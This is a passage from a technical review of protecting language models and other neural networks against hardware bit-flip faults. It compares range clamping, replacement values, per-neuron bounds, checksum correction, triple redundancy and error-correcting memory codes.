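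Neither dropping nor clamping corrects a wrong value within the bounds, so bounds that are too wide let harmful faults through. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in which a fault turns a value of 2 into 1,026. If the next check has an upper bound of 1,000, clamping only reduces the value to 1,000, which is still far from 2. They solve this by carrying over a tighter bound of 10 from the previous layer. With the bound of 1,000, dropping would have turned 1,026 into 0, but neither method would have changed a faulty value of 900.

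In a language model, a single massive activation can widen the bounds of a whole layer. If a down projection normally outputs one value of 2,600 and many small ones, its bounds might be −2,600 and 2,600. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit of a small value multiplies it by 65,536, so a correct value with a magnitude below about 0.04 stays within these bounds even after the flip. For example, 0.02 becomes 1,311, which passes the range check.

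Ma and colleagues couldn't have seen this weakness in their experiments, because they used 32-bit numbers. In that format, the same flip multiplies a small value by 2¹²⁸ and takes almost any value far outside the bounds. Results in float16 may be worse. Separate bounds for each channel would help in most channels, but a channel with a massive activation would still have wide bounds for every token, even though its value is large at only one or two.

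In integer formats, by contrast, a range check has little to catch, because no fault can make an 8-bit integer very large. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) compares several protections in an 8-bit network. There, Ranger takes its bounds from the range of the number format, so it performs no better than plain clipping. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found the same limit with deliberate faults. In their *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, range restriction did not reduce the attack's success rate on six image and speech classifiers.

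Range checks also miss faults that make a large value small. If a massive activation of 2,000 in float16 loses its top exponent bit, it becomes about 0.03, which looks like an ordinary value in the layer. The checksum should show a mismatch, but the range check finds nothing to suppress, and the model continues almost as if the protection had zeroed the activation. To correct this kind of fault, the system has to identify the wrong value and replace it with something close to 2,000.

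## Putting a better value in place of the faulty one

To do better than zero, a protection mechanism has to estimate the correct value. It can base the estimate on the layer's normal range, the faulty number itself, nearby healthy values, or a record of the neuron's usual values.

### Five replacements in image networks

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared five ways to replace faulty values in the image classifiers ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. All five flag values outside the bounds T_low and T_up, which come from fault-free runs. Ranger replaces a flagged value with the nearest bound, and a method they call Clipper replaces it with zero. The other three are meant to partly reconstruct the original value.

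In these networks, each layer's output consists of feature maps, grids whose positions correspond to places in the picture. FmapRescale squeezes the values above T_up in a map f back into the normal range:

r(x) = T_low + (x − min f)(T_up − T_low) / (max f − min f)

This preserves the order of the large values, whereas Ranger turns them all into the same number. But if only one value in the map is too large, that value is max f, so the formula gives T_up, as Ranger does.

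Backflip chooses a replacement value based on which bit probably flipped. In 32-bit numbers, flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a value by 2¹²⁸, and flipping the next bit multiplies it by 2⁶⁴. A value above T_up × 2⁶⁴ must therefore come from a flip in the top bit, so the correct value was below 2, and Backflip inserts 0. It inserts 2 for values between 2T_up and T_up × 2⁶⁴, and T_up for values between T_up and 2T_up.

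FmapAvg replaces an out-of-range value with the average of the values at the same position in all the layer's maps that have no out-of-range values. The table shows how each method would handle two faulty values in a layer with bounds of 0 and 20, if each is the only faulty value in its map.

| Method | 0.5 has become 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 12 has become 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 20 | 20 |
| Clipper | 0 | 0 |
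| FmapRescale | 20 | 20 |
| Backflip | 0 | 2 |
| FmapAvg | average of healthy maps | average of healthy maps |

Backflip replaces faulty values with low fixed values, which Geissler and colleagues preferred as a conservative choice, instead of flipping the bit back. If nothing has changed the faulty number since the flip, dividing it by 2¹²⁸ reverses the error exactly, turning 1.7 × 10³⁸ back into 0.5. This wouldn't work for a weight error, because the neuron's value is then a sum in which rounding has erased the correct terms next to the enormous one.

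Undoing a flip is harder in float16, where flipping one of the top two exponent bits from 0 to 1 multiplies a value by only 65,536 or 256. If a check finds 3,277 in a layer with an upper bound of 20, the correct value could have been 0.05 or 12.8, since a single flip can turn either one into exactly the same bits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the alternative to 12 in the table would be about 10⁻¹⁸, which is easy to rule out.

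With ten faults per image in the sign and exponent bits of weights, the unprotected networks misclassified at least 50 percent of the images they normally got right. With the same number of faults in neuron outputs, they misclassified at least 32 percent. For weight faults, Clipper, Backflip and FmapAvg reduced the rate to about 1 percent or less. Ranger did much worse, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet, and FmapRescale was in between. For neuron faults, Clipper and Backflip kept the rate below 0.5 percent. Ranger was also very effective except in AlexNet, FmapAvg was less effective at the higher fault rate, and FmapRescale did worst. None of the more elaborate methods clearly beat Clipper, which replaces faulty values with zero.

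Chen and colleagues had reported the opposite for VGG16, which gave wrong outputs for three of five inputs when they set out-of-range values to zero. Five inputs are too few to support a firm conclusion, and these may be the five cases in 50,000 in which healthy values exceeded their bounds. If so, the experiment tested false alarms rather than faults. Geissler and colleagues confirmed that no healthy value in their test exceeded its bounds, so they measured only how well each method handled real faults.

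Replacing a critical neuron's value with an average of its neighbours would probably work poorly in a language model. FmapAvg relies on different feature maps of the same image resembling each other. A massive activation usually resembles neither the other channels at its token nor the same channel at other tokens, so averaging over either would give a value close to zero.

### FT2 and the first token

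Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, apply clamping to language models without recording bounds in advance. Recording them from 20 percent of a training set took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on an A100 GPU. Bounds from the wrong kind of text also cause false alarms. When they protected the language model OPT-6.7B with bounds from other datasets, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09 to 1.81 percent without any faults. (They mention only 50 test questions, where one wrong answer would be 2 percent, so they must have averaged over more than one run.)

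FT2 first selects the layers to protect. To find out which ones matter, Sun, Zhu and colleagues protected all the linear layers in GPT-J-6B except one type at a time, then injected faults everywhere. Silent corruption occurred in 0.29 to 0.38 percent of runs when the query, key or widening layers were unprotected, and in 0.75 to 1.82 percent when the value layers, attention output projections or down projections were. From this they derived a rule for identifying critical layers without experiments. A linear layer is critical if no scaling operation or activation function comes between it and the next linear layer. In Llama models, one of the two widening matrices also meets this condition.

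Sun, Zhu and colleagues' explanation, that scaling and activation functions shrink faulty values, is only partly convincing. Before softmax, attention divides the scores by √d, which is about 11 for keys with 128 entries, but a flip can multiply a float16 value by 65,536. Common activation functions also leave large positive values almost unchanged. Softmax does limit the damage from faulty queries and keys, and a later protected layer can catch some errors from an unprotected one. Sun, Zhu and colleagues also found that the non-critical layers hold more values between 1 and 2, such as the 1.586 in their *FT2* slides. A top-bit flip in float16 turns these values into invalid numbers, which are easy to detect.

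FT2 then records the lowest and highest values in each critical layer while the model generates its first output token. The model processes the whole prompt in this pass, so these bounds come from every prompt token.

These bounds are too narrow to use directly. Using them in Qwen2-7B on school mathematics problems made silent corruption more common than it was with no protection, because the model later produced healthy values outside the bounds. Widening the bounds by a factor of 1.25 removed most of the problem, and FT2 uses a factor of 2.

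From the second output token onwards, FT2 checks every value in the critical layers. It replaces values outside the widened bounds with the nearest bound and invalid numbers with zero.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, injecting one computation fault per run in more than 11 million runs. On average, FT2 reduced silent corruption by 92.92 percent and added 3.42 percent to the runtime. The largest runtime increase was 8.91 percent, for OPT-2.7B. With FT2, silent corruption remained in an average of 0.25 percent of runs, slightly more than the 0.204 percent with bounds recorded in advance. It remained in 2.83 percent of runs with Ranger, 2.61 percent with Global Clipper and 0.81 percent with MaxiMals, another range-restriction method.

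This comparison mainly shows that the choice of which layers to protect matters. Ranger checks only activation functions, Global Clipper leaves out the feed-forward linear layers, and MaxiMals leaves out the value layers. The methods may also insert different values. The slides show Ranger replacing a faulty 9 with 0, although Chen and colleagues' method would insert the bound.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues say that out-of-range values in language models must be set to the bound rather than to zero. They base this on the value distributions in one block of Vicuna-7B, where a few healthy outputs of the down projection are in the thousands. They don't report silent corruption rates for setting values to zero. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the difference between the two methods would often be small with one fault per run.

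### What FT2 leaves unprotected

During the first token, FT2 has no bounds yet, so it corrects invalid numbers but not valid ones that are enormous. Sun, Zhu and colleagues argue that this matters little because the first pass takes less than 9 percent of the runtime. When they injected faults into OPT-6.7B only during this pass, with invalid numbers corrected, at most 0.41 percent of runs had silent corruption. The unprotected model's rates over the whole run were 2.62 to 8.56 percent, depending on the type of fault.

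The first pass's share of runtime probably understates its exposure to faults. With a 200-token prompt and a 60-token answer, the first pass handles 200 of the 259 tokens the model processes, so it does about 77 percent of the matrix arithmetic in the linear layers. It takes little time because the GPU processes the prompt tokens in parallel. If faults occur in proportion to the number of operations, most would occur in this unprotected pass. The low corruption rate in the direct test is therefore more reassuring than the runtime argument, but it comes from one model and one set of questions.

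A fault in the first pass can also spoil the bounds. If an output jumps to 32,768, FT2 records that as the layer's maximum and will accept almost any value from that layer for the rest of the answer. A second fault in the same layer is unlikely, but a damaged weight is more worrying because its errors would be present while FT2 records the bounds and would then fall within them. Sun, Zhu and colleagues assume that error correction protects the memory, so they don't test this case.

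FT2 can neither correct a fault in the massive activations of the prompt's first token nor clamp healthy ones, because the model computes them during the first pass. But these activations widen the bounds for every later token. If a down projection outputs 2,600 at the first token, its upper bound becomes 5,200. In float16, a flip of the top exponent bit can then go uncorrected when the correct value is below about 0.08, because the flipped value is still within the bounds.

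### Checking weights, inputs and outputs

Clamping a layer's output leaves the cause of the error in place. *Evaluation and mitigation of faults affecting Swin Transformers* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) reports that restricting outputs alone is less effective in the Swin Transformer, an image classifier, than in older image networks. The paper gives no separate results for that method alone, so the size of the difference is unclear.

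One method checks the weights, inputs and output of each linear layer. It sets out-of-range weights and inputs to zero before the multiplication, then clamps the output. Zeroing a damaged weight usually gives a much better estimate of the correct output than clamping a sum that the faulty term dominates.

Weight faults changed the predicted class in 2.49 percent of cases without protection and in 0.00002 percent with it. For faults in neuron outputs, protection lowered the rate only from 1.73 to 0.87 percent. Weights are easier to protect because they don't change between inputs, so an engineer knows their exact range and the check can never flag a healthy weight.

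The method increased runtime by 68.61 percent, which Gavarini and colleagues attribute partly to their high-level implementation. It also lowered accuracy from 86.09 to 85.21 percent when there were no faults. The weight check can't have caused this drop, so some correct inputs or outputs must have been outside their bounds.

Syed and colleagues' method for object-detection transformers has two versions, which insert different values in place of faulty ones. Global Clipper inserts zero, although one sentence in the paper describes it as truncating values to an interval. Global Ranger inserts the bound. In DINO-DETR, the choice made little difference for weight faults. On one set of driving images, faulty detections fell from 7.0 percent to 1.0 percent with zero and 1.1 percent with the bound. On another, they fell from 8.6 percent to 2.8 percent with zero and 3.3 percent with the bound.

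The position of the check made a much larger difference. Syed and colleagues injected faults into the first of four linear layers in an attention block and turned on Global Clipper in different combinations of layers. Without Global Clipper, 12 percent of detections were faulty. The share fell to 11 percent when only the first layer was checked, 2 percent when only the output projection was checked, and 1 percent when the value and output projections were both checked. FT2's rule selects the same two projections.

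### Means, peaks and other constants

Researchers who study what the parts of a model do also need replacement values, because removing a neuron means putting some other number in its place. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it is an arbitrary value to the model. A neuron's mean over many inputs is usually closer to what later layers normally receive. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that inserting the mean deletes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant.

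Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), compared zero and the mean with two other replacements. Resampling inserts the neuron's value from a different input. Peak ablation sorts the neuron's values into narrow bins and inserts the centre of the fullest bin, which is roughly the neuron's most common value. They replaced a random half of the attention neurons in four models and measured accuracy, in percent:

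| Replacement | Mistral-7B | OPT-1.3B | RoBERTa | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 55.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 44.5 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 41.8 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled, best variant | 27.0 | 29.9 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did best in the three text models, but with half of all the attention neurons replaced, it beat zero ablation by only about 3 to 4 points. In the Vision Transformer, the differences between methods were smaller than the variation between random selections. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced 90 percent of the neurons, zero ablation did better than peak ablation in RoBERTa.

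Resampling did so badly partly because it adds its own variation. Inserting an independent value from the same distribution gives twice the average squared error of inserting the mean. The resampled values also came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which can produce unusual activations.

The other three replacements gave similar results because most attention neurons have values centred on zero, so their mean and peak are both close to zero. The experiment provides little evidence about critical neurons, because it used healthy neurons chosen at random and critical neurons may be centred far from zero.

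No single constant was best across later comparisons either. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero too aggressive, because a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the removed ones were set to zero. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero did best when only the components most relevant to a prediction were left intact. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases when all other components were set to zero, compared with 5 percent for means and 3 percent for resampled values. When the relevant components were replaced instead, the results for the three choices were within seven points of each other.

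Replacing weights with their mean works little better than setting them to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced groups of weights with the overall mean, and the model behaved nearly the same as it did with zeros. The norm of the replacement values was only about 0.2 percent of the norm of the original weights. A better replacement for a damaged weight would have to use information about that particular weight.

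A single mean or peak also fails for a massive activation that occurs only at the first token. Over a long text, the neuron's mean and peak are both close to zero, so replacing the activation with either is practically as bad as setting it to zero. The experiments in which means preserved perplexity averaged the massive activations, not the values at all tokens.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a separate replacement constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, then one constant for all later positions. It chooses the constants to minimize the model's loss instead of the squared error. It leaves the first position unchanged because the value there doesn't depend on the input. Fault protection could store the first position's value and insert it when a check finds an error.

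### Separate bounds for each neuron

A layer-wide range is a poor test for a neuron whose normal values differ greatly from those of its neighbours. *FitAct* (2021) gives every neuron i in a layer its own upper bound λᵢ:

f(x) = x if 0 < x ≤ λᵢ, and 0 otherwise

This formula is for ReLU networks and inserts zero, but values outside the same bounds could be replaced with any other value. Bounds can also come from training. Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, store the largest value that each activation function produces during training and later set anything above it to zero. On synthetic street scenes, simulated faults lowered an unprotected network's overlap score from 78.03 to 64.29 percent, while the protected network scored 77.48 percent. This image network had one bound per activation function, so the experiment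 tests bounds from training but not separate bounds for each neuron.

Separate bounds could also catch a large value that has become small. The largest activation in Llama-2-13B averaged −1,277.5 at the first token, with a standard deviation of 14.6. Bounds for this neuron and position, set five standard deviations either side of the mean, would run from −1,350.5 to −1,204.5. If the value loses its top exponent bit in float16, it becomes about −0.02, which the neuron's own check would flag but a layer-wide check would accept.

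The root-mean-square replacement error would be about 1,278 with zero, 74 with the nearest bound and 14.6 with the stored mean. With bounds this tight, even clamping removes 94 percent of the error that zeroing would cause. The bounds must apply only at token positions where the activation is normally large. At other positions, correct small values would fall outside the bounds and be replaced with huge ones.

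Storing the bounds and means takes little memory. A neuron's lower bound, upper bound and mean take six bytes in float16. Llama-2-7B has 32 down projections with 4,096 outputs each, or 131,072 neurons, so storing the three numbers for all of them takes about 0.8 megabytes, compared with about 13.5 gigabytes for the model. FT2's layer-wide bounds take at most 512 bytes.

Storing values only for critical neurons takes even less space. The values for the neurons that Qin and colleagues identified would take 36 bytes in Gemma-7B and 540 bytes in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, including separate sets for the first token and for all other tokens. Recording the neurons' locations would add a few bytes per neuron.

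False alarms are a greater difficulty than memory. Suppose an engineer records n healthy values for a neuron and uses the smallest and largest as bounds. If the next healthy value comes from the same distribution, it has a chance of 1/(n + 1) of being a new maximum and the same chance of being a new minimum. For N neurons, the expected number of false alarms per token is therefore

2N / (n + 1)

With a million calibration tokens and separate bounds for the 131,072 neurons above, this gives about 0.26 false alarms per token, or one every four tokens. Bounding only five critical neurons reduces that to one per 100,000 tokens. As with layer-wide bounds, clamping the healthy values that trigger false alarms would do less harm than setting them to zero.

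The same arithmetic may explain the accuracy loss in the Swin Transformer. Gavarini and colleagues recorded bounds from 25,000 images and treated every element of a layer's output as a neuron. A layer with 300,000 elements would produce about 24 false alarms per image. They suggest widening the bounds to reduce the loss, but wider bounds also let more faults through.

### Faults in known critical neurons

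Gavarini and colleagues wrote that setting the most critical neurons to zero could be counterproductive and that they need a more specific solution. No one appears to have published an experiment yet that injects faults into known critical neurons of a language model and compares zero, the bound, the mean and the exact value as replacements. The fault studies mostly choose neurons at random, and the ablation studies replace healthy values.

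Researchers could run such an experiment with LLMFI, a fault injector by Huang and colleagues that can damage a chosen location in a model at a chosen moment. They could inject the same fault into the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues identified, at the first token and at later ones, and run the model once with each replacement. The run with the exact value restored would show how much of the remaining loss comes from the replacement. Detection would need a separate test, because a good replacement doesn't help if the check misses the fault.

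The stored mean should work nearly as well as the exact value for massive activations, which hardly vary between texts. It is less likely to work for the keystone neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, since the model failed when Ji and colleagues held 90 of them at their averages for every token. Inserting the mean for one neuron at one token would do less harm. But if a weight error persisted, the mechanism would insert the same mean token after token, and the model would lose the variation it depends on. Protecting such a neuron therefore requires recovering the correct value each time.

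## Recovering the correct value

A system can recover a neuron's correct value only if it keeps redundant information about the computation or the weights. For matrix products, a few extra sums are enough.

### How a checksum locates and corrects an error

Take a layer without a bias, which computes yᵢⱼ = Σₖ xᵢₖ wₖⱼ. Adding up one token's outputs and swapping the order of the two sums gives

Σⱼ yᵢⱼ = Σₖ xᵢₖ (Σⱼ wₖⱼ)

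The left side uses the finished outputs. The right side uses only the token's inputs and the sum of each row of the weight matrix, which an engineer can compute once and store. Without errors, the two sides agree up to rounding. Adding over tokens instead gives a similar check for each neuron:

Σᵢ yᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ xᵢₖ) wₖⱼ

Suppose two tokens have the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of the weight matrix are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct outputs are 19 and 22 for token 1, and 43 and 50 for token 2. A flipped exponent bit then turns the 50 into 200.

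| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Actual sum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Token 2 | 43 | 200 | 243 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 62 | 222 | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The weight rows add up to 11 and 15, so the expected sum for token 2 is 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. Only the sums for token 2 and neuron 2 are wrong, so the error is in token 2's value for neuron 2. Both sums are 150 too high, so the correct value is 200 − 150 = 50. If a row sum disagreed but every column sum matched, the fault would be in the checksum.

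When a model generates text, it processes one token at a time, so a sum over tokens would only repeat the computation. A weighted row sum, which multiplies each neuron's value by its index before adding, can locate the error instead. For token 2, this sum should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, which the system can also predict from stored sums of the weights. The actual result is 43 + 2 × 200 = 443. The difference of 300 is twice the difference of 150 in the unweighted sum, so the error is in neuron 2.

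For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two row sums take about 16,000 operations per token, or about 0.1 percent of the layer's 16.8 million multiplications. The overhead on a GPU is much higher because collecting the sums is slow.

With two sums per row, the method can correct only one error per row. If equal errors hit neurons 1 and 3, the ratio of the differences is 2, and the "correction" changes neuron 2, which was healthy. Enormous errors also cause a rounding problem. If 0.5 becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸, the other entries are lost to rounding in the sum, and subtracting the difference does not give 0.5 back. Subtracting the healthy entries from the expected sum works better, as in 93 − 43 = 50.

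A checksum catches weight errors only if the system stored the sums of the weights before the error occurred. In that case, an error in one weight makes one neuron's value wrong for each token, and the row sums can correct it token by token. If the system computes the sums after the damage, both sides of the equation contain the damaged weight, so they match and the check misses the error.

A checksum can also restore a massive activation that has shrunk from 2,000 to 0.03, because the row sum is then 1,999.97 too low and the system can add that amount back.

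### Protecting attention during training

*ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses checksums to protect attention while a model trains. It targets infinite values, invalid values and finite values close to overflow, because training usually recovers from smaller errors. In four small language models, an infinite value among the attention values always made the training loss invalid, so training could not continue.

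Enormous but finite errors stopped training in 10 to 54 percent of cases when they occurred in the queries and keys, compared with 1 to 6 percent in the values. This is probably because an enormous query or key can make an attention score overflow, and softmax then produces invalid attention weights. Ma and colleagues had found that a model's accuracy, by contrast, was most sensitive to errors in the value layers.

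ATTNChecker groups the six matrix products of attention into three sections and checks for errors at the end of each. In the section that computes the scores, it adds up the input vectors once and sends the sums through the same products as the data. A faulty query corrupts a whole row of scores, but each column then has only one wrong entry, so the column sums can correct them all. A faulty key corrupts a column, which the row sums can correct in the same way. ATTNChecker checks the scores before they are used further because it can't correct an error that has spread over both rows and columns.

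Liang and colleagues injected one error at a time into about 5,000 positions of each output matrix, and ATTNChecker corrected every one. It added about 11 percent to the runtime of attention and 7 percent to that of a training step. Without special GPU code, attention would have taken 62 to 93 percent longer. Skipping some checks based on the assumed error rate reduced the overhead for a training step to at most 3.6 percent. For models with 30 to 100 billion parameters, they only simulated the overhead, which was about 6.3 percent.

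The usual remedy is to reload a saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work. In a comparison that assumed a saved copy after every step, this took up to 49 times as much extra time as correcting the error. Most training runs save less often, so they spend less time saving but would lose more work in a failure.

### Protecting attention during inference

GPUs often compute attention in one fused program that never stores the full table of scores. Checking each matrix product separately requires storing that table, and in one test this ran out of memory at 16,000 tokens. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the checks inside the fused program instead.

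One checksum design adds up every eighth entry, so each row has eight sums instead of one. It can correct up to eight errors per row if no two are a multiple of eight positions apart. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷ in the computation, it covered 92.5 percent of errors, compared with 48 percent for a conventional checksum.

Softmax needs different checks because it isn't linear. Since exp(a) × exp(b) = exp(a + b), the product of the exponentials should match the exponential of the summed scores. If it doesn't, the program computes the exponentials again. For the sum in the denominator, the program only checks that the value lies in the possible range. If it doesn't, the program replaces it with an estimate based on the largest scores. The estimate isn't exact, but its error only scales all of a token's attention shares by the same factor.

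Softmax also subtracts the largest score in each row before taking exponentials. Dai and colleagues leave errors in this maximum uncorrected because the maximum cancels out of the fraction. This works only while the exponentials stay finite and above zero, and they overflow if the maximum is 1,000 too low.

Rounding limits what the checksum can detect. In 16-bit arithmetic, thresholds below 0.4 flagged correct results, while thresholds above 0.5 missed real errors. The best threshold was 0.48. A false alarm does little harm, because the correction is about as small as the rounding error.

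The method added 13.9 percent to attention's runtime on average. In simulations of four small transformers, detection added 4.7 percent to the runtime of the whole model, and correcting one flipped bit in every attention computation added 9.1 percent.

Both systems' overheads are for protecting attention only, although most known critical neurons are in down projections. Extending the protection to down projections should be easy because they are ordinary matrix products. Dai and colleagues say their checksum can be extended to the feed-forward layers.

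### When recomputing doesn't help

If a check can only detect an error, the simplest way to get the correct value is to run the computation again. This works for temporary faults, which rarely recur in the same place. It fails for permanent faults because the same circuit is likely to repeat the mistake, and the matching results then seem to confirm the wrong value. Running the computation on a different chip avoids this problem.

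Using a different chip doesn't help if a weight is corrupted. Recomputing is also unreliable at very high fault rates, as in the test on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Three copies of the critical parts

With three copies, the system can take a majority vote for each bit. If each stored bit flips with probability p, the vote is wrong with probability about 3p², or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ when p = 10⁻⁴. But three copies of everything would triple the memory or the arithmetic, so engineers have to choose what to copy.

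In *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025) used relevance scores to choose which weights to store three times. They triplicated the top 1 percent, which adds 2 percent to the memory for weights. They tested the method on two image networks, AlexNet and VGG16, but not on transformers. On handwritten digits, AlexNet lost at most 2 percent of its accuracy under simulated faults. When they triplicated the largest weights instead, its accuracy fell below 30 percent.

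The experiment simulates an unusual fault, flipping bit 29 of a 32-bit weight, which is the second-highest exponent bit. This bit is 1 in nearly all weights smaller than 2, so flipping it divides the weight by 2⁶⁴ and leaves practically zero. The experiment therefore mainly shows which healthy weights the network can't do without. Relevance scores measure something close to this, so they might work less well against flips that make weights enormous.

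The algorithm also injects faults only into the weights with the highest relevance scores. If Soroush and colleagues used the same faults to test the other selections, those selections left many of the damaged weights unprotected, and the comparison was biased towards relevance scores.

The closest result for transformers comes from OrCA, a chip design by Shi and colleagues that gives extra protection to the 1 to 2 percent of elements that are outliers. It handles both permanent and temporary faults without separate steps for detecting and correcting errors. Because OrCA protects elements on a chip and Soroush and colleagues protect stored weights, the two sets of results don't show which selection method is better.

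Triplicating only the neurons whose removal destroys a model would add little computation or memory. Qin and colleagues found five such neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If all five are in down projections, each is a sum of 14,336 products, and computing them twice more would add about 143,000 multiplications to the roughly 8 billion per token. Two spare copies of their weights would take about 0.3 megabytes. However, this would protect only against errors in computing the neuron itself. If its inputs are already wrong, all three copies will give the same wrong value.

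### Error-correcting codes for stored weights

Error-correcting memory works on lines of fixed length, often 64 or 128 bits. Each check bit records whether the number of ones in a set of positions is odd or even. The sets overlap so that each single-bit flip makes a different combination of checks fail, which identifies the flipped bit. A 64-bit line needs seven such checks, plus one over the whole line to tell two flips from one. These eight check bits add 12.5 percent to the memory, while the nine needed for a 128-bit line add about 7 percent.

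The code corrects only one flipped bit per line. A 128-bit line holds eight 16-bit weights, so the code cannot correct two flips in the same line, even if they are in different weights.

In *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the stored weights and check bits of two small image transformers, ViT-tiny and DeiT-tiny. The unprotected models lost accuracy even at a rate of 10⁻⁸ flips per bit, or about two flips per run in the 32-bit versions. With the error-correcting code, accuracy stayed high at rates up to 10⁻⁵.

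A short calculation gives about the same limit. A 64-bit line has 72 bits including its check bits, so the chance of two flips is about 2,556p². Each model has 181.7 million weight bits in 32-bit format, or 2.8 million lines. At p = 10⁻⁵, fewer than one line per run should contain two flips. At 10⁻⁴, about 73 lines should, and around four of their flipped bits should be top exponent bits, which would be enough to ruin the model.

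Real faults can also bypass the memory's error-correcting code. Ahmadilivani and colleagues cite neutron-beam experiments in which error correction on GPUs reduced silent corruption but didn't eliminate it. Faults in shared memory and in the GPU's scheduler could still produce infinite or very large values.

Deliberate bit flips are harder to correct because they tend to hit neighbouring weights. *SANAI* describes a 500-flip attack on a small image network whose error-correcting code could correct up to four flips per group of weights. The attack put up to 14 flips in a group and left 22 groups uncorrectable. *SANAI* therefore uses a secret key to spread neighbouring weights over different groups. For language models, it reports nearly normal perplexity at error rates up to 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all bits, 39 percent of the weights would contain an error even in an 8-bit format,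 so the rate may apply to something narrower.

Exact correction isn't always necessary. *RangeGuard* stores a short code for the numerical range of each value instead of protecting every bit. It corrects values that have left their range and ignores smaller changes, so the result is approximate but the remaining error is limited.

### Copying the top exponent bit

Ahmadilivani and colleagues also tested MSET, which protects only the top exponent bit of each weight. It copies that bit over the weight's two lowest fraction bits. Before the model runs, the system takes a majority vote among the three bits and restores the original value if one has flipped.

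Overwriting two fraction bits takes no extra memory and had no measurable effect on accuracy. It changes a float16 weight by at most about 0.3 percent. In bfloat16, which has only seven fraction bits, the change could reach 2.3 percent, and Ahmadilivani and colleagues didn't test that format.

With MSET alone, the two models still worked at a fault rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the highest rate at which they worked with the memory code alone. With MSET and the memory code together, they worked at 10⁻⁴, or about 18,000 flipped bits in the 32-bit versions.

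The methods probably combine well because they miss different errors. At an error rate of 10⁻⁴, the code alone would leave about four flipped top exponent bits uncorrected. MSET would correct nearly all of these, since a vote should fail in only about one run in six. The code corrects most of the thousands of flips in other bits, which MSET doesn't address.

### Forcing the top exponent bit to zero

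The top exponent bit of any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude is zero, so the bit's correct value is usually known without a copy. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called FlipGuard. In the paper's GPT-2 model, all but 1,445 of 124 million weights were within ±2. FlipGuard limits the weights to this range during fine-tuning and forces the top exponent bit to zero when the model runs.

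The limit matters because forcing the bit to zero would reduce a weight of 2.5 to almost nothing. With the limit, the weight becomes slightly less than 2, and fine-tuning can adjust the other weights to compensate. MSET doesn't change such weights noticeably, since it copies the bit instead of assuming it is zero.

FlipGuard also injects random bit flips during fine-tuning and penalizes the difference between the damaged model's output and the undamaged model's. This makes the model more tolerant of errors but doesn't restore any values. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy on a sentiment test, which is normally 92.73 percent. The rate is the share of weights with one flipped bit.

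| Protection | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31 | 75.61 | 66.31 | 60.81 |
| Fine-tuning with flips | 82.44 | 77.32 | 72.12 | 70.97 |
| Exponent protection | 84.32 | 78.34 | 74.23 | 71.56 |
| Both | 85.92 | 80.58 | 76.56 | 74.12 |

At a rate of 1 percent, the full method recovered 29 percent of the lost accuracy. It did better on GPT-2's perplexity. The faults raised perplexity from 40.45 to 92.64, and FlipGuard lowered it to 56.29, reversing about 70 percent of the increase. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2-1B scored 44.41 percent without faults, 32.35 percent with them and 38.84 percent with FlipGuard.

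These results are hard to reconcile with the faults that Chen, Tan and colleagues describe. If one random bit flipped in each of 1 percent of GPT-2's weights, stored in 32-bit format, about 39,000 of the flips would hit the top exponent bit. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, eight or nine flips of that bit were apparently enough to ruin GPT-2, yet here the unprotected model still answered three quarters of a two-choice test correctly.

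The standard memory code also raised accuracy surprisingly little, from 75.61 to 76.52 percent. It should have corrected nearly all the damaged weights, because two 32-bit weights share a 64-bit line and about 99 percent of the damaged weights would be next to a healthy one. The simulated faults or the code may have differed from the description, so the results are weak evidence of how much FlipGuard would help on real hardware, and they can't be compared with the rates for MSET.

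Using FlipGuard with a low-memory form of fine-tuning took 22 percent longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Chen, Tan and colleagues do not report how accurate the protected models are when there are no faults.

### Repairing a model after the damage

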